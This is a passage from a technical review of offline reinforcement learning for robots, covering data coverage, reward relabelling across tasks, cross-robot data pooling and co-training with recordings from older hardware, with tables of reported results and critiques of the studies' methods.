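The Hopper result is especially useful because a standard benchmark would not have shown that one policy was much more fragile. Without the disturbance, CQL and OSR scored almost the same, 111.0 and 113.1.

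If the log contains many bad states, returning to any recorded state can leave the robot in a bad one. SCAS, the method from Mao and colleagues, therefore gives more weight to recorded steps that lead to better states. The weight is exp(α × (V(s′) − V(s))), where V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the states before and after the step, and α sets how much the change in value matters. With α = 1, a step that raises the value by 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. A fairly large α was crucial for good performance, but performance was lower at 10, the largest value they tried.

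Across twelve D4RL walking and hopping datasets, Mao and colleagues report total scores of 810.1 for SCAS, 718.8 for IQL and 708.9 for CQL. They also found that SCAS lost less performance than CQL and SDC when they added noise to the robot's actions. But the scores don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar states, because SCAS's steering term also discourages unfamiliar actions. The term kept the value estimates close to the true values without a separate penalty.

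The evidence that steering helps is strongest when something knocks the robot off course, and less consistent on undisturbed benchmarks. In the comparison from Mao and colleagues, SDC's total was 714.6, barely above CQL's, and OSR's was only 606.7. However, Jiang and colleagues had reported that OSR clearly outperformed CQL on a similar set of tasks.

### A soft snake robot with new targets

In *DiSA-IQL*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated soft snake robot, which bends by changing the air pressure in chambers along its body. The robot had to reach a target point on the ground. In the harder test, the training targets all lay in the left half of a ring, and the 500 test targets came from both halves.

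| Test | CQL | Behaviour cloning | IQL | DiSA-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same region as in training | 65.8% | 99.2% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Familiar and new regions | 33.2% | 58.8% | 75.8% | 91.2% |

Cloning was nearly perfect on familiar targets, but its success rate fell by about 40 percentage points when the test included new ones. The harder test combined both kinds of target, so its overall success rates understate how hard the new ones were. If the targets were evenly split and a method reached every familiar one, an overall rate of 91.2% would mean 82.4% success on the new targets. The same calculation for cloning gives 17.6%.

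DiSA-IQL doesn't steer the robot back to recorded states. It adds a penalty to IQL for pairs of states and actions that are rare in the log:

penalty = α × √(2/(N + 1))

Here N is the number of times the pair appears, and α, which shrinks during training, sets the penalty's strength. With α = 1, the penalty is 1 for a pair seen once and about 0.14 for one seen 99 times. More caution about poorly supported actions seems to have helped with unfamiliar targets, so the results don't support treating the two obstacles as entirely separate. CQL also discourages such actions, but it did worst in both tests. He and colleagues note that further tuning might have improved it. They have not yet tried their method on a physical snake robot.

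### When broad data is better than clean data

If unfamiliar states are the main obstacle, a robot may learn more from data that covers more varied states, even if the actions are worse. Park and colleagues tested this in the large maze and on the pen-turning task by recording expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. More noise made the actions worse but took the robot to a wider range of states. IQL generally performed better as the range of states widened, despite the worse actions.

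This does not justify recording random behaviour, because the expert was still in control between disturbances and the log could therefore include recoveries from the states that the noise produced. Park and colleagues recommend prioritizing coverage over quality, particularly around the states that a good policy is likely to visit. They also found that weighted cloning did not make full use of the broader data when the log was small.

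Broad data becomes more valuable when the future task is unknown. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had simulated robots explore without any task reward, then labelled the same recordings with rewards for different tasks. For a two-legged walker, the exploratory data improved performance by 106% over the log of an agent that had been learning to stand, averaged across standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing log was good for learning to stand but transferred poorly to the other tasks.

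With exploratory data, TD3, a standard online method, often beat CQL and other cautious methods, even though it had no special protection against unfamiliar actions. Exploration had added both states and actions to the log, which reduced the need to extrapolate. Broad data can therefore reduce both obstacles at once, so this experiment can't show which was larger.

More exploration is not always better. On a simulated Jaco arm, purely random actions produced more useful data than any of the eight exploration methods Yarats and colleagues tried. Those methods drove the arm to new positions outside the workspace, which the task didn't need, while random actions kept the hand nearer its starting point.

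When the size of the log is fixed, adding broad data can also leave less room for good data. Zhang and colleagues mixed expert and random recordings in datasets of a million steps. For HalfCheetah, raising the random share from 50% to 90% lowered CQL's score from 67.8 to 34.7 and SDC's from 88.4 to 70.2. For Hopper, the same change lowered CQL's score by only 9 points and SDC's by about 4, so the right balance depends on the robot and the task.

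Broad data is therefore the better choice when the robot will face varied starting positions, disturbances or new tasks, and the team has reliable rewards and a method that can use them to reject bad actions. Clean demonstrations are safer for behaviour cloning, or when the rewards are unreliable. Even then, the demonstrations can start from many positions, or an expert can show how to recover from small disturbances. Both approaches add new states without filling the log with poor behaviour.

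Good coverage may still not be enough for long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated up to a billion steps of data for each of four difficult simulated tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They removed test goals that might require the robot to go beyond the data, and checked that data from the same scripts was enough to learn versions of the tasks with fewer objects. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely at rearranging eight cubes.

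The team attributes this largely to value errors that build up over many steps. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, where the learner must choose the right one of two actions in each of up to 4,096 states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The data covered the whole lock evenly. As the lock got longer, a method that updated values one step at a time got worse faster than one that used 64 steps at a time. For a lock with 4,096 states, the longer updates shorten the chain of estimates from about 4,096 links to 64. Methods that shortened the chain also did much better on the robot tasks, where adding data had often made little difference.

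## When does data from other starting positions or other tasks on the same robot help?

Many of the experiments described so far ran in simulators, where recordings are easy to make. A team with a physical arm may have only a few hundred recordings of each task, so it matters whether recordings from other starting positions, or of other tasks, can supply what those recordings lack.

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) tested this on a table-mounted Franka Panda arm in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*. In the simplest of their four tasks, the arm moved to a given position. In the other three, it had to slide a heavy glass lid to a goal, lift it 10 centimetres, or pick it up and place it on a chopping board. The team recorded about 3,000 runs, most of them successful, using competent hand-written scripts because random movements can damage a real robot. They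 recorded over 3,500 more runs to test the learned policies.

They compared behaviour cloning with three offline reinforcement learning methods: IQL, AWAC (which is similar to IQL), and MOReL. MOReL learns a model of the robot's physics from the log and trains a policy on experience the model generates.

Each score in the study is the highest reward the robot reached at any moment in a run, averaged over at least 12 runs, so it isn't a success rate. For sliding, the reward is

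1 − (2 × distance from lid to goal + distance from gripper to lid)

A robot that brings the lid close to the goal therefore gets a high score even if it then knocks the lid away.

### A gap in the middle of the table

Zhou and colleagues removed every sliding run in which the lid started in the centre of the table, trained policies on the remaining runs, and tested them with the lid starting in the centre.

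| Where the lid starts | Training data | Cloning | MOReL | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No centre starts | 0.774 | 0.799 | 0.707 | 0.808 |
| Centre | No centre starts | 0.764 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| Centre | All starts | 0.791 | 0.776 | 0.813 | 0.811 |

Removing the centre data did not change IQL's score and lowered cloning's by 0.027. If the distances in the reward formula are in metres, that drop is equivalent to leaving the lid about 1.4 centimetres further from the goal. Zhou and colleagues call the drop significant, but it is small in practical terms. Even without recordings from the centre, cloning did almost as well there as on the right, where it had plenty.

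This test shows interpolation, because the missing region lay between two that the log covered, as in the earlier example. A network that can reach for a lid on the left and on the right may only need to blend the two movements to reach one in the middle. The experiment doesn't test a lid that starts beyond the edge of the recorded area.

Goals outside the demonstrated range are harder to reach. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) reports tests that left a range of goals out of the demonstrations for tasks such as pushing, stacking and insertion. Performance was generally high for goals inside the demonstrated range and lower for goals outside it, and most of the differences between methods appeared only outside it.

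Even a small shift can matter if the recordings cover few positions. In one task from *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy cloned from 50 human demonstrations succeeded 94.7% of the time after a shift of 5 centimetres and 68.7% after 10. A policy that started from one demonstration and improved through its own practice succeeded 52.7% and 14.0% of the time. Further practice with a training curriculum raised those figures to 68.7% and 28.7%. The researchers attribute the gap from the cloned policy to the wider range of states in the human demonstrations and to differences in how people and the robot moved.

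On the Franka arm, offline reinforcement learning also did better than cloning when the goal moved. The goal was fixed in every recording of sliding, but in this test it followed the outline of a circle, a square or one of the digits 3, 5, 6 and 8. The cloned policy seemed to get stuck, and failed to complete the circle, the square and the 8. The other three methods largely traced the whole curves. Each part of a curve may resemble a short recorded slide, in which case the recordings already contained most of the movements the robot needed.

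### Giving old recordings new rewards

A recording of another task has the wrong rewards for the new one, but a program can recalculate them if the reward is a formula based on the recorded state. For example, a sliding record contains a state, an action, the next state and a sliding reward. The program turns it into a lifting record by replacing the sliding reward with the lifting reward. The states and action remain valid because the arm and the lid obey the same physics in both tasks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that robotics teams often use a trained classifier to provide the reward when they have no formula.

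The formulas for the lid tasks show what one task can contribute to another:

| Task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Slide | 1 − (2 × lid to goal + gripper to lid) |
| Lift | 0.57 − gripper to lid + height of lid, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Pick and place | 1 − 0.9 × (lid to goal + 2 × gripper to lid) + height of lid |

If the gripper moves from 20 centimetres away from the lid to 5 centimetres away, the reward, with distances in metres, rises by 0.15 for sliding, 0.15 for lifting and 0.27 for pick-and-place. The first part of a sliding run therefore counts as progress in all three tasks. But once the robot has hold of the lid, dragging it 10 centimetres towards the goal adds 0.2 to the sliding reward and nothing to the lifting reward.

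A relabelled sliding run can teach a robot to reach and grasp the lid, but it contains no example of lifting the lid. IQL scored just 0.258 at lifting when trained only on sliding data.

Relabelling rewards doesn't help cloning, which ignores them. Zhou and colleagues list the policies' inputs as the arm's readings, the object's position and the goal's position, and don't mention a task label. A policy cloned from data on several tasks may therefore have had little information about whether to lift the lid or slide it.

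### Mixing three tasks with one lid

The table shows how each method did at lifting and pick-and-place after training on different combinations of recordings.

| Task tested | Training data | Cloning | MOReL | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Lift | 0.823 | 0.678 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| Lift | Slide | 0.582 | 0.606 | 0.638 | 0.258 |
| Lift | Slide and lift | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.899 | 0.863 |
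| Lift | All three | 0.609 | 0.896 | 0.728 | 0.684 |
| Pick and place | Pick and place | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.601 |
| Pick and place | Slide | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Pick and place | Slide and lift | 0.605 | 0.636 | 0.813 | 0.842 |
| Pick and place | All three | 0.640 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.833 |

MOReL's lifting score was 0.606 when Zhou and colleagues trained it on sliding data alone. It rose to 0.726 when they added lifting data and to 0.896 when they also added pick-and-place data. Because the first policy had no lifting data, the fairer baseline is the 0.678 that MOReL scored with lifting data alone, and the improvement over that is still large. Zhou and colleagues suggest that MOReL's model of the physics can benefit from any real recording, whatever task the robot was doing.

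The other methods got worse at lifting when trained on all three tasks' data. IQL fell from 0.863 to 0.684 when pick-and-place data was added to data from the other two tasks, and cloning fell from 0.823 on lifting data to 0.609 on the full mixture. Lifting made up 42% of the recorded steps in the two-task log and 24% in the three-task log. The extra steps are all correct examples of physics, but they give a policy that stays close to recorded behaviour more examples of behaviour that is wrong for lifting. This may explain why MOReL benefited and the others didn't, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

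More surprisingly, IQL scored 0.601 on pick-and-place when trained on recordings of that task and 0.842 when trained on recordings of sliding and lifting, none of which show the lid being placed on the board. The team watched the robot and saw that policies trained on sliding data were better at grasping. The robot has to grasp the lid before it can place it, so better data for this shared stage can make up for having no examples of placing it.

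The team's scoring method also favours this outcome. If the robot drags the lid to within 5 centimetres of its target, with the gripper 5 centimetres from the marker that the cameras track, the formula gives 0.865 before any bonus for height. A score of 0.842 therefore doesn't show that the robot placed the lid on the board. IQL had also started from an unusually low score, since cloning reached 0.818 with the same pick-and-place recordings.

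Differences of a few hundredths in the table mean little, because scores typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 from run to run. The team also counted p-values below 0.1 as significant, and with so many combinations, some would fall below that threshold by chance. The larger changes are more reliable: MOReL's improvement at lifting had a p-value of 0.003, and when the team retrained the most important policies with different random seeds, no average changed by more than 6%.

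### When extra data pulls a policy the wrong way

Yu and colleagues had already shown in simulation that a cautious method can get worse when it is given more data. They trained CQL to make the two-legged Walker2d robot run forwards, run backwards and jump. With 5,000 steps of expert data for jumping, its average total reward on that task was 1,575. This fell to 885 when the team added about 141,000 relabelled steps of poorer running data.

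CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is in the data. Suppose the right move for jumping appears 90% of the time in the expert data for some state and 5% of the time in the running data, and the running data has 28 times as many records of that state. In the combined log, the move appears about 8% of the time. Although the log still contains all the expert's records, the penalty for always making that move rises from 0.11α to about 11.6α.

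But sharing all the data between tasks raised the average total reward from 285 to 748 when all three tasks had data from mediocre policies. The extra records gave CQL more evidence about the outcomes of its actions, and no task had near-expert data for the other tasks' records to outnumber.

Conservative data sharing (CDS), the remedy from Yu and colleagues, chooses recordings automatically. It relabels a record from another task, then estimates its value with the same cautious value function used for training. It adds the record to the new task's data only if the estimate is at or above a chosen percentile of the estimates for that task's own records.

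CDS avoided most of the harm at jumping, but its score of 1,418 was still below the score with jumping data alone. It did better when the task's own data was insufficient. On four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, average success was 33.4% without sharing, 59.4% with all the data and 70.1% with CDS. A stricter version, which accepted only records that brought the data closer to the learned policy, averaged 49.3% because it rejected too much useful data.

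Another test used ten simulated tasks with camera images. Sharing everything improved success at all seven lifting tasks but reduced it at all three placing tasks:

| Task | No sharing | Everything shared | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift banana | 20.0% | 41.8% | 53.1% |
| Lift food box | 39.1% | 58.5% | 61.4% |
| Place in bowl | 80.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| Place on plate | 86.1% | 78.7% | 85.8% |

The robot was already good at placing, so shared data could help less and hurt more on that task. Averages over all ten tasks were 60.8% without sharing, 66.4% with everything shared and 74.8% with CDS. Sharing recordings only between tasks that people had grouped under the same skill averaged 62.3%. However, CDS selects data using value estimates, which are least reliable where the log contains little data.

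Tasks that share a network can also interfere with one another, because an update that helps one may make another worse. Researchers are still working on this. *DaCe-DT* (2026) trains on up to 50 simulated tasks for the same robot. It compares its method with one that gives each task its own subset of the network's weights to reduce this interference.

Poor recordings of the same task can cause similar trouble. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) used the TriFinger, a robot with three short arms that handle a cube inside a bowl-shaped arena. They compared training on a full expert dataset, on half of it, and on that half plus an equal number of runs by a weaker, noisier policy. The half-size dataset shows how much of any decline comes from having fewer expert runs. The table gives success rates on the real robots with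 each method's default settings. CRR is another form of weighted cloning.

| Task and method | All expert | Half of the expert data | Same half plus weak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, cloning | 74% | 66% | 48% |
| Push, CRR | 87% | 78% | 84% |
| Lift, cloning | 27% | 15% | 2% |
| Lift, CRR | 57% | 38% | 17% |

Adding the weak runs did not hurt CRR's performance on pushing. On lifting, halving the expert data lowered CRR's success rate by 19 percentage points, and adding the weak runs lowered it by another 21. Tuning CRR's settings reduced that second drop to 8 points. To lift the cube, the robot must turn it, grip it, raise it and hold it at the right angle, and if it drops the cube, it often has to start again. A policy that copies even a few of the weaker movements may therefore lose all its progress.

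Gürtler and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the cube was in the goal pose at the end. In the real expert lifting data, 66% of runs succeeded, but the cube had reached the goal pose at some point in 87%. A score based on the best moment of each run, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, would have missed many of the failures.

### Connecting an old skill to a new one

Old recordings can be useful even if they contain no success at the new task. In *COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020), a robot learned to take an object out of a drawer that was always open in the task's own recordings. In older recordings, the robot followed scripts to open and close drawers and move other objects around, but it never touched the object inside the drawer. COG gave every old record a reward of 0, then trained with CQL on both sets together.

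The Bellman update links the two sets. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an open drawer is 20 steps from a reward of 1. That state is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the old data shows the robot opening a closed drawer in 30 steps, the closed drawer is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The robot can therefore learn to open the drawer first, even though no recording shows both stages and no old recording earned a reward.

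| Starting condition in simulation | CQL, new task's data only | Cloning, all data | COG, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 98% | 63% | 98% |
| Drawer closed | 0% | 23% | 68% |
| Open drawer above in the way | 0% | 34% | 78% |
| Object in front of the drawer | 0% | 22% | 76% |

The old data let COG handle new starting conditions without doing worse at the familiar one. Cloning on the mixture got somewhat better at closed drawers but succeeded far less often with open ones. The old scripts also took irrelevant or unhelpful actions, such as placing objects in front of the drawer, and cloning imitates these like any other recorded action.

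The order of training mattered too. When Singh and colleagues first cloned the old data and then trained on the new task with offline reinforcement learning, the policy never succeeded from any new start. They suspect that it forgot the old behaviour. On a real arm, COG took the object out of a closed drawer in 7 of 8 trials, while a policy cloned from hand-picked successful runs never did. With only 8 trials, COG's true success rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

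COG needs the two sets of recordings to overlap. If the old data ended with drawers half open and the new data began only with drawers fully open, the value learned from the new task might not propagate back to the old recordings. A network can overcome a small difference by treating similar images alike, but the team can't assume that it will.

A reward of 0 was correct for COG's old data, because none of it completed the new task. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that zero rewards often work well even when they are wrong for some records. The wrong rewards make the value estimates less accurate, but the extra data can improve coverage enough to outweigh this. A team can also estimate missing rewards from labelled examples, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement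 Learning* (2024) does with a form of regression.

*Actionable Models* (Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues, 2021) needs no task rewards because it treats every recorded state as a possible goal. A run that passes through states A, B and C is a successful example of getting from A to B, from A to C and from B to C. The robot receives a camera image of the desired result and chooses the action it estimates is most likely to lead there. The team trained one policy on over 800,000 runs from 12 grasping and placing tasks, recorded by seven KUKA arms over the equivalent of more than six months of continuous operation.

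This relabelling produces only successes, so the data contain no evidence that any action fails. Ordinary Q-learning with these labels scored 0% on all the real tasks. Actionable Models therefore looks for unrecorded actions with high estimated values and trains those values towards 0, much as CQL does.

The relabelled goals also stay within single runs. To learn across runs, Chebotar and colleagues pair part of a run with a goal from anywhere in the dataset. The reward is the estimated chance of reaching that goal from the last step of that part. If another run shows how to get from there to the goal, the value learned from it can pass back into the first run. Without this "goal chaining", success at placing objects in containers fell from 66% to 8%, probably because the grasp and the placement were often in separate recordings.

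The policy was also a useful starting point for new tasks with little data. With fewer than 10,000 runs of each task, training from scratch gave success rates of 0% for grasping a box, 4% for a banana and 1% for milk. Starting from the goal-reaching policy raised these to 27%, 20% and 20%. In simulation, though, a single policy for all goals often did worse at a task than a policy trained only for that task. The goal image must also match the current scene, so a person first has to arrange the objects as desired and photograph them.

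### Reading a recording instead of training on it

A general-purpose AI model can use a recording without any training. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on a wheeled base. The model received camera images and wrote programs to drive the robot to a lift and press the call button.

To test new starting positions, the team selected one successful run and gave the model a recording of it, made up of a written summary, camera images from 22 moments, and a timed log of the commands and joint positions. They ran two trials from each of nine new starts, one with the recording and one without it. The new starts were 10, 50 or 100 centimetres from the original.

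| Distance from original start | Average time without recording | Average time with recording | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 15 min 25 s | 5 min 44 s | 63% |
| 50 cm | 15 min 50 s | 6 min 37 s | 58% |
| 100 cm | 14 min 39 s | 5 min 48 s | 60% |

All 18 trials succeeded, so the recording made the robot faster but didn't enable it to do anything new. The arm's movements changed most. The recording included a set of joint angles that put the gripper in a good position to press the button, and the model reused them from all nine starts. The average number of joint commands fell from 24.7 to 4.6, while wheel commands fell only from 36.2 to 31.9, because the robot still had to find its way from a new place.

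The commands and joint positions seem to have been the most useful part of the recording. In trials from the original starting position, the average time was 1,025 seconds without a recording, 878 with only the written summary, 851 with the summary and images, and 321 with the commands and joint positions as well. He and colleagues didn't test the joint positions on their own, so it isn't clear how much the rest of the recording added.

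Training on a recording changes a network's weights, which can affect how the robot acts in every later situation. When GPT-6 Astra read the recording, its weights stayed the same, and each trial began in a new session with no memory of the others. The model could also take the arm position from the recording and use the current images to plan a different route. A training method has to infer from its data which parts of a run matter. A few good records can also have little influence among thousands of others, as happened with the jumping robot.

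Reading one recording is enough only because the model can already do so much, including interpreting images and writing control programs. The model also gains no lasting skill, so it has to read the recording again in the next session. Even with the recording, the robot took about six minutes to press a button, much of it spent waiting for the model, which would be far too slow to catch a slipping cube. In *RoboDemo* (2026), which combined the two approaches, a trained policy attempted five tasks left out of its training, using human demonstrations it received only at run time.

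A recording can also mislead a model that reads it. When He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the simulated recording to use with a physical robot in a different lobby, the model first moved left in two of the three trials and then had to correct to the right, apparently because it was following the old route. With a recording from the physical robot, it reached the button from two new starting positions in 270 and 360 seconds, but the team ran no trials from those positions without the recording.

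## When does data from another robot or older hardware help?

Recordings from another robot can supply skills that a robot's own data lacks, but they can also make a working policy fail because the two robots may differ in physical form, or embodiment. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lifting a cup, where the goal stays the same but a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp. Even when two robots accept the same command to move the gripper, the physical result may differ.

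### Pooling recordings from many robots

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt to combine such data, converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories to one format, giving over a million runs by 22 kinds of robot. For training, it reduced each arm's commands to seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. It did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers could be positions in one dataset and velocities in another. The same seven numbers could therefore produce very different movements on different robots.

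"Open X-Embodiment" trained policies on data from nine arms. A small network, RT-1-X, beat the original laboratories' own policies on four of five small datasets, with an average success rate 50% higher. On large datasets, it did worse than RT-1, the same network trained on data from only one robot.

| Test | RT-1, one robot's data | RT-1-X, nine robots' data | RT-2-X, nine robots' data |
|---|---|---|---|
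| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X, with 35 million weights, was too small to fit data from so many robots. RT-2-X has 55 billion weights and avoided the decline, although it was also trained on images and text from the web.

RT-2-X also gave the Google robot skills that appeared only in recordings of the WidowX arm. Success on these tasks was 27.3% with the Google robot's own data and 75.8% with all the robots' data. Without the main WidowX dataset, success was 42.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on those recordings. The experiments did not test robots that were absent from the training data, and O'Neill and colleagues had no rule for predicting when combining data from different robots would help.

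Later results have been mixed. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, note that adding other robots' data often does little better than using the target robot's data alone. In their simulated kitchen tasks, each target arm had 50 human demonstrations per task, plus a larger set of recordings from three other arms. The policy also learned to predict things that look similar on any robot, such as the path the gripper would trace across the camera image. With this added training, 3,000 demonstrations per task from other arms often worked as well as 900 from the target arm. But when the target arm's gripper didn't appear in the other arms' data, the policy did much worse than with 900 demonstrations from the target arm. The simulated arms also all used the same type of command and controller, which is rare in real collections.

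Adding data from more kinds of robot may not help much with a new arm or gripper. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2026) found that a wider variety of arms and grippers raised success on a new one only from 42% to 44%. Paired demonstrations, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same places and software matches up the recordings moment by moment, helped much more. For changes of arm or gripper, success averaged 23 percentage points higher with paired data than with unpaired data. For changes of camera angle or appearance, greater variety steadily improved performance. Perhaps a network can learn to ignore the background from varied images, but needs examples of matching actions to learn how one gripper's movements correspond to another's.

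On real arms, policies trained only on an existing WidowX dataset had a 0% success rate on two of the dataset's tasks when run on a different robot. Adding paired recordings raised success to as much as 75% for putting a strawberry in a pot and 65% for stacking blocks. This gain could have come from the pairing itself or from having any data that links the two robots. The simulated tests separate these two effects because they kept the amount of data the same.

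### New cameras and a new gripper on the same humanoid

A hardware upgrade is a smaller change than a switch to another robot, because much of the robot stays the same. In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed humanoid on wheels before and after an upgrade. The old version had three ordinary cameras and a gripper controlled by position. The new one had three fisheye cameras with a wider, sharper view, and a gripper that could also control its force. The arms and base were the same. Each version had its own low-level controller that converted the desired gripper opening into motor commands, which already removed part of the mismatch.

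The team compared behaviour cloning on new-hardware data alone with co-training, which trains one policy on data from both the old and new hardware. All policies started from π0.5, a model pretrained on other robot data. During co-training, each example was equally likely to come from the old or the new hardware, and the policy received no label identifying which. The old data comprised 17.1 hours of flower insertion and 45.5 hours of pen insertion. The table shows success rates on the new hardware, with 60 real trials per condition.

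| Task | New-hardware data | New data alone | Old and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower insertion | 4.3 hours, early | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flower insertion | 15.6 hours, refined | 23.3% | 86.7% |
| Pen insertion | 18.6 hours, early | 56.7% | 65.0% |
| Pen insertion | 13.6 hours, refined | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| Pen insertion | 32.2 hours, both | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Wang and colleagues propose that the benefit of old data has three phases, depending on how well the robot can do the task with new data alone. When this baseline is below roughly 15–20%, old data has no measurable effect. Between about 20% and 75%, it adds 15 to 63 percentage points. Above 75%, it adds at most 15 points, because there is little left to improve.

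Adding the 4.3 hours of early new-hardware data raised the old robot's success at flower insertion from 50.0% to 78.3%. The same co-trained policy stayed at 10.0% on the new hardware. The two datasets therefore had useful information in common, even though only the old robot benefited from combining them.

### Why might old data need a threshold?

Wang and colleagues explain the threshold using gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per network weight, showing how the training error changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Let g_old and g_new be the gradients for the old and new data. A small training step of size η on the old data changes the error on the new data by approximately

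−η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If g_new is (1, 0) and g_old is (0.5, 1), the product is 0.5, so a step on the old data also reduces the new error. If g_old is (−0.5, 1) instead, the product is −0.5 and the step increases the new error.

According to their theory, the sign depends on whether the network can distinguish the stages of a task, such as approaching, grasping and inserting. A network that confuses them may apply an old example of inserting a flower to a moment when the robot should be approaching it, so the gradients cancel or conflict. Once the network can tell the stages apart, old and new examples of the same stage push the weights in similar directions. Above the threshold, the predicted gain is

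κ × (1 − SR) − δ(SR)

SR is the success rate with new data alone, κ is a constant for the task, and δ is the harm from conflicts between the two hardware versions. The first term shrinks as SR rises. Wang and colleagues expect δ to start small and perhaps grow as success nears 100%.

This account is plausible, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. The proof assumes that a higher success rate means a better ability to distinguish stages, and that gradients disagree when the network confuses those stages. The team did not record the gradients from each source during training. Training errors with and without old data were similar at low baselines and differed more at higher ones, which fits the theory but could have other causes. The baseline also comes from a different policy than the co-trained one, which learns from both datasets from the start and so never passes through the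 state used to predict its gain.

The pen results don't fit the formula well. With refined data, the baseline was 71.7% and the gain was 26.6 points. If δ doesn't fall as success rises, the formula predicts a gain of at least 41 points at the early batch's lower baseline of 56.7%, which is also in the phase where old data should help most. The actual gain was 8.3 points, with an approximate 95% range of −9 to 26 points. The refined batch had fewer hours than the early one, so something besides the baseline and the amount of data seems to matter, perhaps how consistent the demonstrations are.

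The flower result has a related problem: the quantity and quality of the data changed together. The second batch was 3.6 times as long, and it came from operators who had stricter training, placed objects more precisely, and had their recordings checked for quality. Any of these changes could have made the old data more useful. The threshold of 15–20% lies between the two flower baselines, 10.0% and 23.3%, but the team tested nothing in that range. At the lower baseline, each condition had 6 successes in 60 trials, so a gain of up to about 10 points could have gone unnoticed.

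The way the team scored the task could explain part of the pattern, because a flower insertion succeeds only if every stage does. If there were three equally difficult stages, an overall success rate of 10% would mean about 46% success at each. Raising each stage to 56% would increase the overall rate by only 8 percentage points, while the same improvement from 80% per stage would add 22. But something else must also have limited the old data's value in the early test, because the jump from 23.3% to 86.7% corresponds to about 34 extra points per stage, and the same improvement would have taken the weaker policy from 10% to about 52%.

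### Deciding when to stop collecting new data

The strongest evidence for the phases comes from a different task, in which the robot had to drive to a kettle, lift it with both arms, carry it to a plant and pour. Wang and colleagues changed only the amount of new data, using the same 8 hours of old data each time.

| New-hardware data | Picking up kettle, new data alone | Picking up kettle, old and new | Watering plant, new data alone | Watering plant, old and new |
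|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1.5 hours | 51.7% | 91.7% | 40.0% | 78.3% |
| 8 hours | 86.7% | 85.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |

The gains at 1.5 hours are too large to be chance, and they show that old data can make up for a shortage of new data once there is some new data. But the test doesn't show where the threshold is, because it has no watering baseline between 1.7% and 40.0%. Across all tasks, only two policies for the new hardware had baselines below the supposed threshold, one for flowers and one for watering.

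Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for collecting data:

1. Estimate the task's difficulty, and from that the success rate at which old data should start to help.
2. Train a policy on the new data alone and measure its success rate.
3. If the rate is below the threshold, collect more new data. If it is above, add the old data and co-train.

The team measures difficulty as H = L × log(1/ε), where L is the number of decisions in the task and ε is the allowed error in metres. Watering takes about 21 decisions and allows an error of about 12 centimetres, so its H is about 44, close to pen insertion (42) and below flower insertion (60). The team expected a low threshold for watering, and a pilot test suggested that one or two hours of new data would be enough.

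Converting H into a success rate is the least certain step. Wang and colleagues write that neither insertion task benefited near a baseline of 10%, but the lowest baseline they report for pens on the new hardware is 56.7%. They call the link between difficulty and threshold a prediction that still needs testing on more robots and with other models.

The rule's main reported benefit is cutting the new recordings needed from 8 hours to 1.5. Co-training with 1.5 hours of new data gave 78.3% success at watering, compared with 75.0% for 8 hours of new data alone. This reduction depends on already having 8 hours of old data, and it doesn't count the time needed to train and test the policy in step 2. The team also chose the three amounts in advance, so it didn't test how well someone would do by following the rule step by step.

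After a similar upgrade, a team could take a simpler approach and include its old recordings from the start, measure the co-trained policy, and stop collecting new data when the policy is good enough. This might work almost as well, since none of the small declines after co-training in these experiments was statistically significant. In the watering test, it would also have meant stopping at 1.5 hours, because co-training with 8 hours of new data did no better. The approach would be much riskier with robots that differ more.

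### Sixteen legged robots, one policy

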